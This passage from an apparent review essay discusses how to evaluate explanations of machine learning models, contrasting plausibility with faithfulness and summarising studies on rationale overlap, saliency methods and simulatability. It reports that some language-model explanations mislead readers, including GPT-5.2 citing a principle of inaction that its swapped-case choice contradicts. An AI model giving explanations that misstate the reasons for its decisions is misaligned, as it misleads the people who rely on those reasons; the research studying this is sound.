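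*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports the common criticism that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" evaluates only the accuracy of the model, not the faithfulness of the explanation. This may matter less to someone who is testing the model, but the check evaluates the model only if the explanation is faithful.

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that an unreasonable-looking explanation may come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method. Suppose a team has 100 models, and 30 of them rely on evidence that people would reject. With a faithful method, 27 of those 30 have low overlap with human rationales, as do 7 of the 70 good models, perhaps because annotators left out some evidence. A model with low overlap then has a 79% chance of being faulty (27 out of 34). With a method whose highlights have nothing to do with the model,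 half of each group might have low overlap. The chance is then 30% (15 out of 50), the same as it was before the test.

So the team has to establish faithfulness first, by some means other than overlap, such as checking that the method finds planted cues in the same kind of network. Overlap can't establish faithfulness. If five methods were applied to the Marsh model and four of them highlighted "warm" and "funny", picking the method with the best overlap would discard the only one that found the problem. Jin and colleagues make the same point about debugging, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes it about plausibility scores in general.

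High overlap with human rationales is decent evidence that a model uses sensible words if the explanation method has been proven faithful, but it is not evidence that the model combines those words sensibly. If the method learned to imitate human rationales, high overlap is hardly evidence about the model.

Researchers can also use human rationales to change the model itself, which Jin and colleagues consider legitimate. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that pushing a model's attention towards human rationales often helped no more than pushing it towards random words. Human rationales did better when the researchers had altered the punctuation in the training reviews so that it gave away the label. But SHAP's highlights didn't change in line with the model's attention, so a model that attends more to the words people marked may not rely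 on them more.

### What people can do with an explanation

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) judged explanations by whether they helped people predict a model's labels. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the model's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images. Some participants also saw explanations for the first five images, but nobody saw explanations for the new ones, so an explanation could not help just by revealing the label. The study had 1,150 participants and three tasks.

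The scores below divide people's accuracy by that of a group that never saw explanations, so 1 means no benefit:

| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
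| Highlights unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first model told wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow. Annotators asked to mark the evidence for "wolf" would probably have marked the animal, so a highlight on the snow would have overlapped very little with their markings, even though participants needed that highlight to see what the model relied on.

Faithfulness scores didn't predict usefulness well either. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting the highlighted parts of the image, and found that it had a weak and possibly negative relation to usefulness. In the two tasks where explanations helped, the least useful methods were among the best on the deletion test. The comparison covered only six methods and one kind of test, so it is far from proving that faithfulness doesn't matter, and the deletion test may be a poor measure of faithfulness.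 But researchers can't replace a plausibility score with a deletion score and assume that users will benefit.

No method helped people on the task where the model had to tell kit foxes from red foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because highlights show people where to look but not what to look for. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help much if you can't tell whether their shape or their size counts. A highlight could be both plausible and faithful and still have this problem.

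A written explanation can name the feature. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 language models answer yes/no questions, for example about whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what each one would answer about a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. Because the prediction concerns a new case, repeating the original answer doesn't give the game away, which was the problem that leakage-adjusted simulatability had to correct for. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

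gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points it could have risen. Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a gain of between 11% and 37%. Gains varied widely around the average, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

Some explanations were misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle sounds reasonable, but a reader who believed it would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would let the car continue into the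 women.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more helpful in every family, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge, but the difference was small. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. In every family, the replacements produced between 88% and 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations. So most of the benefit came from reasons that another capable model could have written without access to the first one. Similarly, GPT-4's word rankings worked well for BERT in Lu and Ma's study.

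Comparisons like this are worth copying. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that a language model's account of a human decision counts as an explanation only if it does better than weaker alternatives, such as good reasons made up by a storyteller who knows what the person chose. The main gap in Mayne and colleagues' study is that its predictors were also language models, so it doesn't show that people would have learned as much.

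Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, want researchers to test whether explanations help people make better decisions. They say that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", but also that people should weigh a model's explanations as arguments rather than value them for revealing how the model reached its conclusion. These two positions are hard to reconcile for every kind of user.

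A doctor considering a diagnosis can check the evidence in an explanation against the patient's records, and true evidence is useful even if the model never relied on it. Plausibility ratings from other doctors could help choose a system for this purpose, provided someone also checks the facts and includes cases where the model is wrong. But someone disputing a refused loan needs the reasons that decided their case, because a sensible-sounding reason that played no part in the decision would lead them to fix the wrong thing.
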